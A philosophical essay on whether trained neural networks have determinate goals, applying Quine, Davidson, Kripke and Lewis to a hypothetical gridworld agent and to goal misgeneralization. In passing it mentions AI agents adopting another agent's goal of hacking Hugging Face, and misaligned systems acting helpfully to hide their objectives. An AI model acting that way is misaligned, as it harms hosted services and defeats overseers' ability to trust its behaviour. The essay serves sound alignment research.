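# Indeterminacy of goal content and rule-following skepticism for trained networks

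## The question and the terms it needs

The indeterminacy of goal content is the thesis that no fact settles which of several goals a system has. Philosophers first argued for theses of this kind about people. W. V. O. Quine held in 1960 that no fact determines which of several rival translations of a speaker's words is correct. In the 1970s Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how anyone could work out a person's beliefs and desires from the plain facts about him. Jerry Fodor worked in the 1980s on what makes an inner state represent one thing when several different things cause it. In 1982 Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein the doubt now called rule-following skepticism: perhaps nothing about a person makes it true that she follows one rule rather than another that has given the same results so far.

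These arguments also apply to trained neural networks. People who build networks want to know what goals the networks have, but a network's training is often equally consistent with many goals.

### Networks, training and reward

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers, and its output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe language models as functions that typically have billions of weights, and say that engineers cannot fathom those weights. The weights stay fixed while the network runs, but the activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes, change with each input.

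A training program sets the network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on many cases, scores the results, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the score. In reinforcement learning, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, and the score comes from a reward, a number the program assigns at each step.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the usual definitions. A reward function R assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. A policy π is the mapping from what the system observes to what it does (strictly, to the probabilities of its possible actions). Training favors policies with a high expected return:

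V(π) = average of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. The average is over the training distribution, the range of situations from which the program draws its cases.

In that paper, "reward function" and "goal" are two names for one mathematical object. This convention is harmless in a proof, but it can hide the question of whether a trained network has the reward function as its own goal. The reward function is part of the training program. An engineer wrote it, anyone can read it, and deleting it after training does not change how the network acts. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that the trained agent may not adopt it as a goal.

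### What it means to say that a network has a goal

Some people think that saying a trained network has a goal means nothing, or nothing literal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an old reflex to say that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. In response, the paper cites Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of treating a thing as having beliefs and goals because doing so helps to predict it. It also cites an incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, not a human, supplied that goal. The paper treats precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" as work still to do.

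For now, a thin sense of "goal" is enough. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, uses the word in a purely behaviorist way, so that an agent has goals if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs. This leaves open whether the agent feels anything when it fails. Similarly, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) thinks a thermostat plausibly has the goal that the temperature be 70 degrees, whether or not it has desires in the ordinary sense. So we can ask which goal a network has without first deciding whether machines have minds.

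A thin goal still has content, because some outcomes satisfy it and others do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of a desire to smoke a Bolivar Number 3 cigar, which a Café Crème will not satisfy. The same entry quotes Paul Boghossian's remark that the skeptical arguments, if they work at all, work against anything with content, mental or not. If he is right, defining goals without reference to minds does not avoid those arguments.

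### Three goals for one network

A hypothetical network moves an agent around a square grid, one cell at a time. In training, every grid is 10 by 10, the agent starts in a random cell, and the only green cell is always in the top-right corner. When the agent reaches the green cell, the program gives a reward of 1 and the run ends. After enough training, the agent takes a shortest route to the top-right corner from any starting cell. The network can also process grids of other sizes, although none appeared in training.

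Three candidates for its goal are:

- GREEN: reach the green square.
- CORNER: reach the top-right corner.
- SWITCH: reach the green square on grids up to 10 by 10, and the top-right corner on larger ones.

Each goal corresponds to a reward function that gives 1 on arrival at the right cell and 0 otherwise. On a grid of side n with green cell g and corner cell c, GREEN rewards arrival at g and CORNER rewards arrival at c. SWITCH rewards arrival at g if n is 10 or less, and at c if n is greater than 10. In training, n is always 10 and g is always c, so all three functions give the same reward at every step of every run. Each policy's expected return is therefore the same under all three, and the trained policy scores perfectly on each.

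Suppose the engineer had written CORNER into the reward program instead of GREEN and kept the same random choices. Every reward during training, not just the final score, would have been the same, so every weight adjustment would have been the same too, and she would have ended up with an identical network.

Tests outside the training distribution can distinguish between the candidate goals. The table shows which cell an agent would head for if it competently pursued each goal.

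| Grid | Position of the green square | GREEN | CORNER | SWITCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | top-right corner | corner | corner | corner |
| 10 by 10 | elsewhere | green square | corner | green square |
| 12 by 12 | top-right corner | corner | corner | corner |
| 12 by 12 | elsewhere | green square | corner | corner |

Move the green square to the bottom left of a 10 by 10 grid, and GREEN and CORNER call for different behavior. Say that the agent goes to the green square. That tells against CORNER. It does nothing against SWITCH, which agrees with GREEN on this grid and would agree with it wherever else on a 10 by 10 grid the engineer cared to put the square. Only a larger grid, with the green square out of the corner, can separate those two. And if the agent goes to the green square on a 12 by 12 grid, there is a cousin of SWITCH that changes over at 12 instead of 10, and another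 that changes over at 50. (Kripke's own example was "quus", an invented operation that matches addition on every sum a person has so far worked out.)

SWITCH is a silly goal, and an engineer would be right to bet against it. The skeptic asks what fact would make that bet a winning one.

GREEN and CORNER are both plausible. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent ignored it and went to the upper right corner. They concluded that it had learned a proxy goal, one that differs from the intended goal but calls for the same behavior throughout training. They wrote that other objectives might also explain what their agents did, but that the existence of a plausible proxy was enough for their purposes.

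Measuring the goal does not resolve the indeterminacy, at least if the measurement uses only training behavior. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that assuming it optimizes for that goal predicts its choices well. The GREEN, CORNER and SWITCH hypotheses make the same predictions on the training grids, so all three get the same score.

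### Not knowing, and nothing to know

So far, the problem is only that the available evidence fits several hypotheses, one of which may still be true. Philosophers call this underdetermination. For example, nobody knows how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the morning of his death, but he did have a definite number.

Indeterminacy means that no fact, known or unknown, makes one of the hypotheses true and the others false. Hamlet's blood group is indeterminate, for example, because Shakespeare did not give him one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* classes underdetermination as an epistemological thesis, about what evidence can support, and Quine's indeterminacy as a constitutive one, about whether there is any meaning to know.

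Underdetermination is easy to confuse with indeterminacy, and Noam Chomsky accused Quine of doing so. Chomsky objected that all theories outrun their evidence, including those in physics, yet nobody concludes that there is no fact of the matter about tables and trees, and he saw no reason to treat translation differently. Quine answered that indeterminacy was an additional claim, that translations would still vary even if the whole truth about nature were fixed. It is fair to question whether he was entitled to that claim, but he was surely right that it is additional. Kripke's skeptic similarly grants his opponent complete knowledge of her own past behavior and her own mind, then asks which fact makes it the case that she meant addition.

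According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, Quine held that most attributions of belief are true or false because some state of the person's nerves makes them so. He made an exception for beliefs such as belief in the essential nobility of man, which can be hard to tell from lip service. In such cases, nothing in the person's nervous system, and so nothing they do or would do, determines whether they hold the belief. Goals might likewise be mostly determinate but indeterminate in some cases.

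An agent's goal could be indeterminate even if an engineer had tested the agent on every grid it can take in. A lack of tests would not itself make the goal indeterminate, since the network is a fixed function and there is a fact about what it would do on each of those grids. Suppose the tests show that the agent goes to the green square on every grid up to 10 by 10 and to the corner on every larger one. SWITCH fits this behavior perfectly, but so does the description that the goal is always GREEN and the network mistakes the corner for the green square on grids larger than 10 by 10. Both descriptions predict the same moves. If something inside the network or in its past favors one of them, the goal is only underdetermined, and the engineer has more work to do. If nothing anywhere favors either, the goal is indeterminate, meaning there is no fact about which of the two goals the network has.

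*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why goals and beliefs are harder to infer together for language models than for animals. An observer can make a reasonable guess at an animal's drives (feeding, fleeing, fighting, mating) and work out from its behavior what it must believe. With a language model, both are unknown at once, so attributions are very underdetermined. A footnote adds that there may be no "ground truth" about which set of beliefs a system really has. This is a much stronger claim than that goals and beliefs are hard to infer, and evidence of the difficulty does not by itself support it.

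The difference matters because "aligned" is partly a word about goals. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, under which designers should assure that the "goals and behaviours" of highly autonomous systems align with human values. Suppose the designers of the grid network wanted GREEN. Then "this system is aligned" is true only if GREEN is the network's goal. Under underdetermination, that sentence is true or false and the engineer is unsure which. She can run larger grids, look inside the network, put her confidence at 90 percent, and later find out that she was wrong. Under indeterminacy between GREEN and SWITCH, nothing makes the sentence as it stands true or false, so it is hard to see what she would be 90 percent confident about.

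Public arguments against alignment do not always distinguish these. The philosopher Marcus Arvan, writing in Scientific American in January 2025, called alignment "a fool's errand" and said the basic issue was scale. An argument from scale alone concerns how much anyone could check, and leaves open that there is a goal to find. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) raises the worry that designers cannot give a system a law against injuring people if it has no concept of injury, so whether humans share its contents must be settled before anyone can even think about alignment.

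Indeterminacy would also be a problem for pessimists about alignment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior is an increasingly weak signal of alignment, because a system with misaligned objectives may behave helpfully when doing so serves those objectives. This warning presupposes that there is some objective behind the behavior. If there is none, the claim that a system is secretly misaligned has the same problem as the claim that it is aligned. Indeterminacy would not affect claims about behavior alone, such as the claim that the agent will reach the green square on any 10 by 10 grid. A claim about goals might also still be true if it were true on every assignment of goals and beliefs that fits the facts, an approach logicians call supervaluation.

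### What could fix a goal

If some fact does settle the matter, the obvious candidate is a fact about behavior, meaning both what the network does and what it would do on grids that nobody has shown it. Davidson's interpreter had to work from behavior alone.

Lewis allowed his interpreter all the physical facts about a person, and Chalmers adapts the idea to computers. For a network, Chalmers counts its structure, weights, activations, inputs and outputs among the relevant facts. He suggests that standing attitudes would lie in the weights and momentary attitudes in the activations. The grid network, for example, might contain a component that responds to green and steers toward it, or one that registers the size of the grid and changes the destination.

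Chalmers also lists history, and allows for facts about the environment. On the grid, history could favor GREEN as the network's goal, because the engineer wrote GREEN into the reward program. But writing CORNER would have produced the same weights by the same steps. Anyone who says that her choice gave the network its goal must therefore accept that two networks could have different goals even if they had identical weights and would always behave identically.

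The remaining candidate is the practice of the people who attribute goals. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits the system it models. Part of their argument is that there is no easy way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it, even though winning a tennis match and winning it within a certain margin, for example, are different goals. They say that what counts as wanting cheese is "up for negotiation", and they propose that researchers study goals within simulations of social practices. On a view like theirs, whether the grid network has GREEN or SWITCH depends partly on what people who use the word "goal" would count as having one.

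## Interpreting a network from its behavior alone: Quine and Davidson

An engineer who watches the grid network's agent to work out its goal is in much the same position as the linguist Quine described in *Word and Object* (1960). The linguist visits a people whose language no outsider has learned, with no interpreter or related language to help him. He can observe only what strikes a speaker's senses and what the speaker then does. From this he must write a manual that pairs every sentence of the language with a sentence of English. Quine called this radical translation.

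A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". To test the guess, he says "Gavagai?", sometimes with a rabbit in view and sometimes with an owl, and notes whether the speaker assents. (He first has to work out which noise means yes, and Quine suggests repeating the speaker's own remarks back to him to see which noise that usually gets.) Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, together with those that would prompt him to dissent. "Gavagai" and "Lo, a rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning. So far the linguist is doing ordinary induction and can find out if he is wrong.

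The linguist then tries to translate the word "gavagai" on its own. It might apply to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits, or to brief stages in the lives of rabbits, and nobody can point to one of these without pointing to the others. He could point to the ear, then to the foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. A yes seems to support "rabbit". But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he must already have translated the phrase "is the same as". If that phrase really means "is part of the same rabbit as", a speaker who talks only of rabbit parts would also answer yes, so the linguist can make up for a change in one entry of his translation manual by changing another. Quine concluded that linguists could write incompatible manuals that each fit everything the speakers say and everything they would say under any possible stimulation.

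A network's policy takes the place of these dispositions to speak, since it determines what the agent would do on every observation. GREEN and CORNER are therefore not rivals in Quine's sense, because they require different actions once the engineer moves the green square.

Writers on AI have borrowed "gavagai" for cases easier than Quine's. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, use it to argue that a chatbot's fluent English does not show that it means by its words what people mean by theirs. They want researchers to align a system's concepts with human ones before trying to align its values. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, uses the same example and compares the classifier to Quine's linguist. A photograph of a wolf on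 grass would reveal this classifier's mistake, but Quine's problem remains even after a system has passed every such test. His argument also challenges Rane and colleagues' view that a shared conceptual structure, rather than linguistic performance, should decide whether a person and a machine understand each other, because Quine doubted that there was a determinate structure of meanings behind the performance. In later remarks quoted in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, he described his target as "the uncritical notion of meanings".

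### Reference and whole sentences

Quine later gave a general recipe for producing rival interpretations, which he called proxy functions. A proxy function f pairs each object with an object, and never pairs two objects with the same one. Take every name of an object x to be a name of f(x) instead. Take every predicate to be true of f(x) exactly when the old predicate was true of x. Then for any name a and predicate F:

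"a is F" is true on the new reading if and only if it is true on the old one.

Quine's example pairs each thing with its cosmic complement, the universe apart from that thing. "Fido is a dog" becomes the claim that the universe minus Fido is a universe minus a dog. This claim is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original, so an interpreter can't tell from a speaker's assent which of the two the speaker means.

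Proxy functions support the thesis that reference is inscrutable, meaning that no fact settles which objects a speaker's words pick out. Quine also held a stronger thesis about whole sentences, that one translation manual might turn a sentence into a true English sentence and another into a false one, with differences elsewhere in the manuals to compensate. The difference between these theses matters a great deal for goals. If only reference is inscrutable, the same outcomes satisfy a goal however we describe it, but if whole sentences are indeterminate, rival descriptions of the goal may require different outcomes.

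Quine's argument for the stronger thesis starts from physics. Two theories, A and B, can fit all possible observations equally well but differ about what lies behind them. Suppose two linguists who accept A are translating a foreign physicist. They translate his reports of observations the same way, but one then attributes A to him and the other attributes B. Neither linguist believes B, and both find it clumsy, but it fits the physicist's reports just as well as A does.

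A physicist who chooses A over B has accepted an account of all the particles there are, which settles the choice in physics. It does not settle the linguists' question of which theory the foreigner holds. That question remains open even after all the physical facts are fixed, which is what Quine meant when he told Chomsky that indeterminacy was additional to underdetermination. Quine also held that where no physical fact makes a difference there is no fact at all, so there is no fact about whether the foreigner believes A or B.

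The weak step is the claim that the physical facts, which include the state of the foreigner's nerves, leave his theory open. Quine granted that a bilingual might have some neural state that pairs up the sentences of her two languages, but replied that a second bilingual could speak each language in just the same way with a different neural pairing. This shows that nerves can vary while speech stays the same, but not that nerves have no bearing on what each woman means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related objection that Robert Kirk made in 1986, which seems right. Kirk objected that Quine's argument works only if the matched observation sentences exhaust the facts about translation, and that anyone who grants this has already granted indeterminacy without any appeal to physics.

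### Davidson's interpreter

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson asked the linguist to construct a theory of what the speaker's sentences mean, as well as pair sentences with sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* describes this as an empirical theory that explains the speech of people encountered in the field or in line at the supermarket.

The interpreter knows neither what a speaker means nor what he believes, and both affect which sentences he holds true. If he says "Gavagai" as a hare runs by, then either the word covers hares or he has mistaken a hare for a rabbit. Davidson's remedy was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are mostly consistent and mostly true about the things around him, and with the beliefs held fixed she can work out the meanings. Davidson thought charity was required because, if we could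 not find a creature mostly right by our own standards, we would have no reason to credit it with beliefs at all. On the reading in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he treated beliefs as constructs of our theories that help explain what people say and do.

Belief trades off against desire in the same way, and this is the trade-off that matters for an agent that never speaks. A woman who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. Davidson knew the problem from decision theory, where a choice depends on how probable the agent thinks each outcome is and how much she values it. He later tried to determine belief, desire and meaning together.

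Suppose that the engineer moves the green square to the bottom-left corner of a 10 by 10 grid, and the agent runs to the top-right corner anyway. Perhaps it wants the corner and knows perfectly well where it is going. Or perhaps it wants the green square and falsely believes that the square is still in the top-right corner. There is also a whole range of possibilities in between. Let the green square be worth 1 to the agent, and let v be the value it places on the top-right corner for its own sake. Let q be the probability it gives to the green square's being in the top right, with 1 − q for the bottom left. If it starts equally far from both, going to the top right is worth v + q and going to the bottom left is worth 1 − q. So it runs to the top right whenever

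v > 1 − 2q.

Agents with different beliefs and values can behave the same way here. An agent with no doubt about where the green square is (q = 0) must value the corner at more than 1. If q is 0.3, any value above 0.4 is enough. If q is 0.6, the agent need not value the corner at all.

An engineer who follows the principle of charity should set q at 0, which gives the agent a true belief and the goal CORNER. This is a sensible default, but it has little support here, because networks do make errors on inputs unlike those in training, and a false belief about one square is a modest error. With a person, we would look for signs of the same belief in other behavior. A man who thinks the shop is shut stays at home and also tells his neighbor not to bother going. The grid agent only ever runs to a cell, so its supposed belief about the green square cannot show up in any other behavior.

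### Permuting the squares

A more extreme reinterpretation is possible even when the agent makes no apparent mistake. If we number the columns 1 to 10 from the left and the rows 1 to 10 from the bottom, the top-right corner is (10, 10). On the ordinary interpretation, an agent in cell (3, 4) believes it is in (3, 4) and wants to reach (10, 10). It also believes that "right" moves it one column to the right and "up" moves it one row up, so we predict seven moves right and six up, in some order.

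We can now rotate the grid by half a turn in everything we attribute to the agent, replacing each cell (a, b) with (11 − a, 11 − b). Under this interpretation, the agent in (3, 4) believes that it is in (8, 7) and wants to reach (1, 1). It also believes that "right" takes it one column to the left and that "up" takes it one row down. To get from (8, 7) to (1, 1), it has to go seven columns left and six rows down, so we predict that it will choose "right" seven times and "up" six times, exactly as we did under the original interpretation.

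The same construction works for any one-to-one shuffle π of the cells, not just the half turn. Whenever a move takes the agent from x to y, we attribute to the agent the belief that the move leads from π(x) to π(y). A series of moves then leads from the agent's real position x to the corner c exactly when the agent believes that it leads from π(x) to π(c). The shortest routes therefore match, so the predicted actions are the same from every starting cell.

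Charity rules out this interpretation, since on the half turn every belief the agent has about its own position is false. The skeptic can repair it with Quine's method by permuting the relation "is in" along with the cells. An agent is *opposite* a cell when it is in the cell a half turn away. The agent in (3, 4) now believes that it is opposite (8, 7), and it is. All its beliefs are true again, so charity gives no reason to reject the interpretation. But the agent's goal is now to be opposite (1, 1), which it can achieve only by standing in (10, 10).

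The skeptic can change which outcome would satisfy the agent only by making its beliefs false. If he keeps its beliefs true, the satisfying outcome stays the same. Davidson compared indeterminacy of interpretation to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperatures in different numbers. The comparison fits the repaired permutation, so an engineer who cares where the agent ends up can ignore that permutation. But it is wrong for the agent that runs to the corner while the green square is elsewhere, because different outcomes would satisfy the rival goals. In that case, the engineer can reject GREEN only by refusing to attribute one plausible mistake to the agent.

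### Beliefs and desires in language models

Language models produce far more varied behavior than the grid agent, which gives an interpreter more evidence. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) consider what follows if interpretationism is true. This view, which they trace to Dennett and Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. A good explanation in their sense makes accurate predictions that are easy to derive and cover many circumstances we can specify independently. Explaining a person's behavior by a desire for coffee does well on this test, but explaining an apple's fall by a desire to fall does badly, because we can tell when the apple has the desire only by watching it fall. Lederman and Mahowald also deny that ELIZA, an early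 chatbot, has such states, because treating it as a lookup table predicts its blunders better.

Lederman and Mahowald's main evidence concerns invented names. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to pick a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre. That is hard to explain if language models are like libraries or photocopiers, whose words have meaning only because some human author meant something by them, since Lederman and Mahowald stipulate that no author in the training data used the name for him. They think the same idea can account for most of what a model writes. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it, so the name's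 reference to Robespierre would not be puzzling if the model has intentions.

Perhaps some human's intention does the work instead. Lederman and Mahowald go through the candidates:

- The people who gave feedback in training. Models without such feedback, they conjecture, could manage the task well enough.
- The model's makers. One team might build a model only to measure the probabilities of sentences, and another might build the same model as a chatbot, yet its words would seem equally meaningful.
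- The user. A random process could have produced the prompt.
- The reader. They think this is the most promising option, but a frog that evolved to croak something like "rain" only on the night before a rainy day would then apparently be speaking English.

They admit that one could deny that the new names refer to anyone. They claim only to have found some evidence that language models have attitudes, and they make no claim about whether the models are conscious.

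Even if they are right that the model has intentions, that does not settle which ones it has. They mention that it might intend to refer to Robespierre, or to whatever "Robespierre" refers to, "among many other possible explanations". Their requirement that predictions be easy to derive can eliminate some rival interpretations. Predicting the grid agent from SWITCH takes an extra check on the size of the grid, and predicting it from shuffled beliefs takes an extra conversion at every step. An interpretationist can treat this convenience as part of what makes it true that the agent wants one thing and not another, whereas Quine regarded such preferences only as good practice for translators. But convenience cannot decide between every pair of interpretations, since "it wants the corner" and "it wants green and always thinks that green is in the corner" are about equally easy to use.

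### Replies to Quine

Gareth Evans argued in 1975 that a theory of meaning must explain how speakers understand new combinations of familiar words, not just match sentences. Suppose speakers combine their word for "white" with "gavagai". If "gavagai" applied to rabbit parts, they should assent to "white gavagai" on seeing a brown rabbit with one white foot. If they assent only when the whole animal is white, the rival translator has to say that their "white" means "part of a white animal". But that translation doesn't fit their use of the same word for clouds and huts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard have defended Quine against objections of this kind by arguing that a translator can always add further complications, however unnatural.

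Evans's demand has some force against piecemeal reinterpretation but much less against a proxy function, which changes every name and predicate together and so preserves all the structure. The grid agent's behavior also has little structure to which the demand could apply. If the agent also fetched green keys and avoided green doors, an interpreter who said that it was wrong about green squares would have to explain why it was right about green keys.

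John Searle objected in 1987 that he knew perfectly well that he meant rabbits, and not rabbit parts, when he said "rabbit". Quine's reasoning applies to English as much as to any foreign language, so it implies that there was no such fact for Searle to know. Searle concluded that the behaviorism behind the reasoning must be false. Nobody can claim such first-person knowledge on behalf of the grid network, but this doesn't settle whether people are in a better position than machines.

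One can also object to the behaviorism without appealing to the first person. M. G. Yoes presents the complaint that Quine should have treated "meaning" as a theoretical term like those in any other science, since his own "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" did so much damage to reductionism. If only behavior counts, it is unsurprising that meaning turns out to be indeterminate. Quine defended his view by arguing that people learn a language from what others observably say and do, so nothing hidden from observers could be part of what the words mean.

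That defense is reasonable for words, which people use to communicate, but much weaker for goals. The grid network's training program scored only the agent's moves, much as a child's teachers respond only to what she says aloud. But an agent can have a goal without anyone recognizing it, so there is no obvious reason to think that behavior exhausts the facts about that goal. The engineer can also read every weight in the network, and Lewis's interpreter, unlike Quine's linguist, is allowed to use such facts.

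## Interpreting a network from all its physical facts: Lewis

David Lewis gave his interpreter much more information than Davidson did. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who wants to find out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means. She starts with all the physical facts about Karl and nothing else about him. These include how he moves, the mass and charge of every particle in him, his physical history, and how all of this would have gone in other circumstances. Lewis calls these facts P, and the interpreter's problem is to solve for the rest given P.

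Lewis wanted to know how far the physical facts determine the mental ones. He was not proposing that anyone try to work out a real person's beliefs and desires from P, which would be impossible. He assumed that two Karls exactly alike in P could not differ in their beliefs or desires, so if P does not settle what Karl believes or desires, the answer is indeterminate. For the grid network, P includes every weight, the activations that any input would produce, and the whole course of training.

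The interpreter needs principles that connect P to Karl's desires, and Lewis took these from common sense. In his view, something counts as a person's system of beliefs and desires if and only if it more or less conforms to the platitudes that everyone accepts about beliefs and desires. He kept scientific discoveries out of the principles because a theory built on them would be about something other than beliefs and desires. On this view, an engineer's discoveries about the grid network would be part of P but could not change what it takes to have a goal.

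### The six principles

The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis uses decision theory to spell this out: Karl's action at a given time should have the highest expected utility of those available to him, according to the beliefs and desires we attribute to him. Suppose the grid agent starts in cell (3, 4), and γ, the factor that makes later rewards count less, is 0.9. The shortest route to (10, 10) takes 13 moves, so a reward of 1 on arrival is worth 0.9¹², or about 0.28. A route with one wasted move and another to undo it takes 15 moves, so the same reward is worth 0.9¹⁴, or about 0.23. The shortest route is therefore the rational choice, equally so under GREEN, CORNER and SWITCH.

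Under the Principle of Charity, an interpreter should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. A crude version gives him our beliefs and desires, but Lewis preferred one that takes Karl's life history into account. On this version, a single way of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's given his. A single set of basic values should also lead to our desires given our beliefs, and to Karl's given his. An interpreter should therefore attribute to Karl the mistakes she would have made in his place.

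This matters for the agent that still runs to the top-right corner after the engineer moves the green square to the bottom left. Crude charity favors CORNER, as Davidson's principle did. Lewis's version makes a mistaken belief that the square is still in the top right only slightly easier to excuse. The square was there in every training run, which might mislead anyone, but the network's input now shows it at the bottom left, and a person who saw it there would hardly go on believing it was somewhere else.

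Charity helps even less with basic values, since few people want to stand on a green square, or in the corner of a grid, for its own sake. Lewis knew that training can change what a person values (someone may learn to like raw eel), but that we can't work out exactly how from common sense. He proposed to ignore such effects and apply the principle loosely. For a person, this leaves out some acquired tastes, but the grid network started with random weights, so ignoring the effects of its training leaves out everything it could want.

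The other four principles concern language. To apply them, suppose that the network had a second output, which printed made-up words such as "glim".

- The Principle of Truthfulness: if "glim" is true only when there is a green square on the grid, the agent should want to avoid printing it at other times, and should expect the same of whoever it exchanges words with.
- The Principle of Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should give the truth conditions of everything the network can print.
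- The Manifestation Principle: what the network could be made to print should normally express its beliefs, unless it has some reason to deceive.
- The Triangle Principle: the agent's beliefs and desires should be the same whether the engineer states them in English or in the network's own words.

The actual network prints nothing, so these principles do not narrow down its goal. Lewis would not have minded, because the method he favored first uses Rationalization and Charity to settle beliefs and desires, treating speech as one more kind of behavior, and only then works out what the words mean. He hoped this first step could be taken alone without losing any determinacy.

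The language principles have much more material to apply to in a language model, but they still would not let us infer its goals directly from what it writes about them. Lewis stated the Manifestation Principle for beliefs, and admitted that he did not quite see how to state a companion principle for desires.

### Two equally good solutions

Lewis thought there were several reasons P might not determine a single answer. He accepted Quine's point that the truth conditions of whole sentences do not determine what each word contributes. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every principle perfectly, and different compromises give different answers, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he refused to believe that two interpretations could both satisfy every principle perfectly and still differ on what Karl wants. Anyone who proved that the known principles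 allowed this, he wrote, would "have proved that we have not yet found all the constraints".

He called this a credo, and it is reasonable when applied to people. We are surer that Karl wants his dinner than of any list of principles, so a list that doesn't settle whether he does must be incomplete. Nobody is that certain of the grid network's goal. If we found two perfect interpretations of the network, a principle might be missing or there might be no fact about its goal, and the credo gives no reason to prefer the first explanation.

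An engineer's hard cases are likely to force an interpreter to compromise. One example is the agent that follows the green square on grids up to 10 by 10 and runs to the corner on larger ones. Under SWITCH it has a strange desire, and under GREEN it has false beliefs. Both interpretations violate Charity, and Lewis has no rule for weighing one violation against the other. He himself expects indeterminacy in such cases.

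Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that if several interpretations tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that the interpretations conflict. We can then attribute to him only the attitudes on which they all agree or, "more daringly", every attitude that any of them assigns.

Lewis also stopped interpreting Karl in isolation. He considers a mass-produced calculator in which a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17, because of what that state usually does in calculators of that model. In one defective calculator, the state does something else. Lewis says that this calculator still has that number in register 17, because we interpret its states by what they usually do in calculators of its kind.

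It is hard to say what kind a network belongs to. Suppose the engineer trains ten networks from different random weights. When she moves the green square, nine of the agents follow it and the tenth runs to the corner. Networks that start from different random weights need not end up with any internal state in common, so the tenth may have no state that she can interpret by the standard of the other nine. She may then be unable to treat it as a defective GREEN network in the way that Lewis treated the calculator as defective. Lewis foresaw a similar problem with people. He wrote that if their hardware differed enough, Karl's kind might contain only Karl and some of the ways he might have been.

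### Natural properties

In 1983 Lewis also argued that the Rationalization Principle by itself allows preposterous interpretations, even if the interpreter knows how every inner state responds to evidence and produces behavior. Take two possible situations that are exactly alike in everything the grid agent observes and does. In the first, reaching the green square has no effect outside the grid. In the second, it also deletes a file on another computer. Suppose we say that the agent gives the first situation a probability of 0.9 and a value of 1, and the second a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0. The expected value of reaching the square is

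0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

We can now swap the two pairs of numbers, so that the first situation has a probability of 0.1 and a value of 0, and the second has a probability of 0.9 and a value of 1. The expected value is still 0.9, so we predict the same behavior. But we now say that the agent wants the file deleted and thinks it probably will be. Since the agent never observes the file, nothing it could see or do would count against this.

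Charity can help here, because nothing in the agent's training gave it a reason to expect or want the file to disappear. But Lewis thought that Charity itself needed an objective distinction between more and less natural properties. The most natural properties are fundamental ones, such as unit charge, and a property is less natural the more complicated its definition in terms of them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* explains, he held that more natural properties are objectively more eligible to be what a thought is about. An interpreter should presume that a man wants a long life, rather than a contrived goal that coincides with a long life unless he was born on a Monday. Lewis thought this presumption was part of what makes it true that the man wants one and not the other, rather than a guess about psychology.

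This gives Lewis an answer to the skeptic who asks what fact makes it right to bet against SWITCH. A definition of GREEN has to mention only the green square, while a definition of SWITCH must also mention the corner and the grid size at which the goal changes, so GREEN is the default when both fit equally well. This default matters most for grids where behavior can't settle the question, either because the grid is too large for the network to process or because the agent only wanders. If the agent instead runs to the corner on large grids, and the engineer finds a component that registers the grid's size and changes the destination, she has a positive reason to attribute SWITCH. Lewis allowed that people can adopt odd goals, but only if something about those people makes the ordinary interpretation fit badly.

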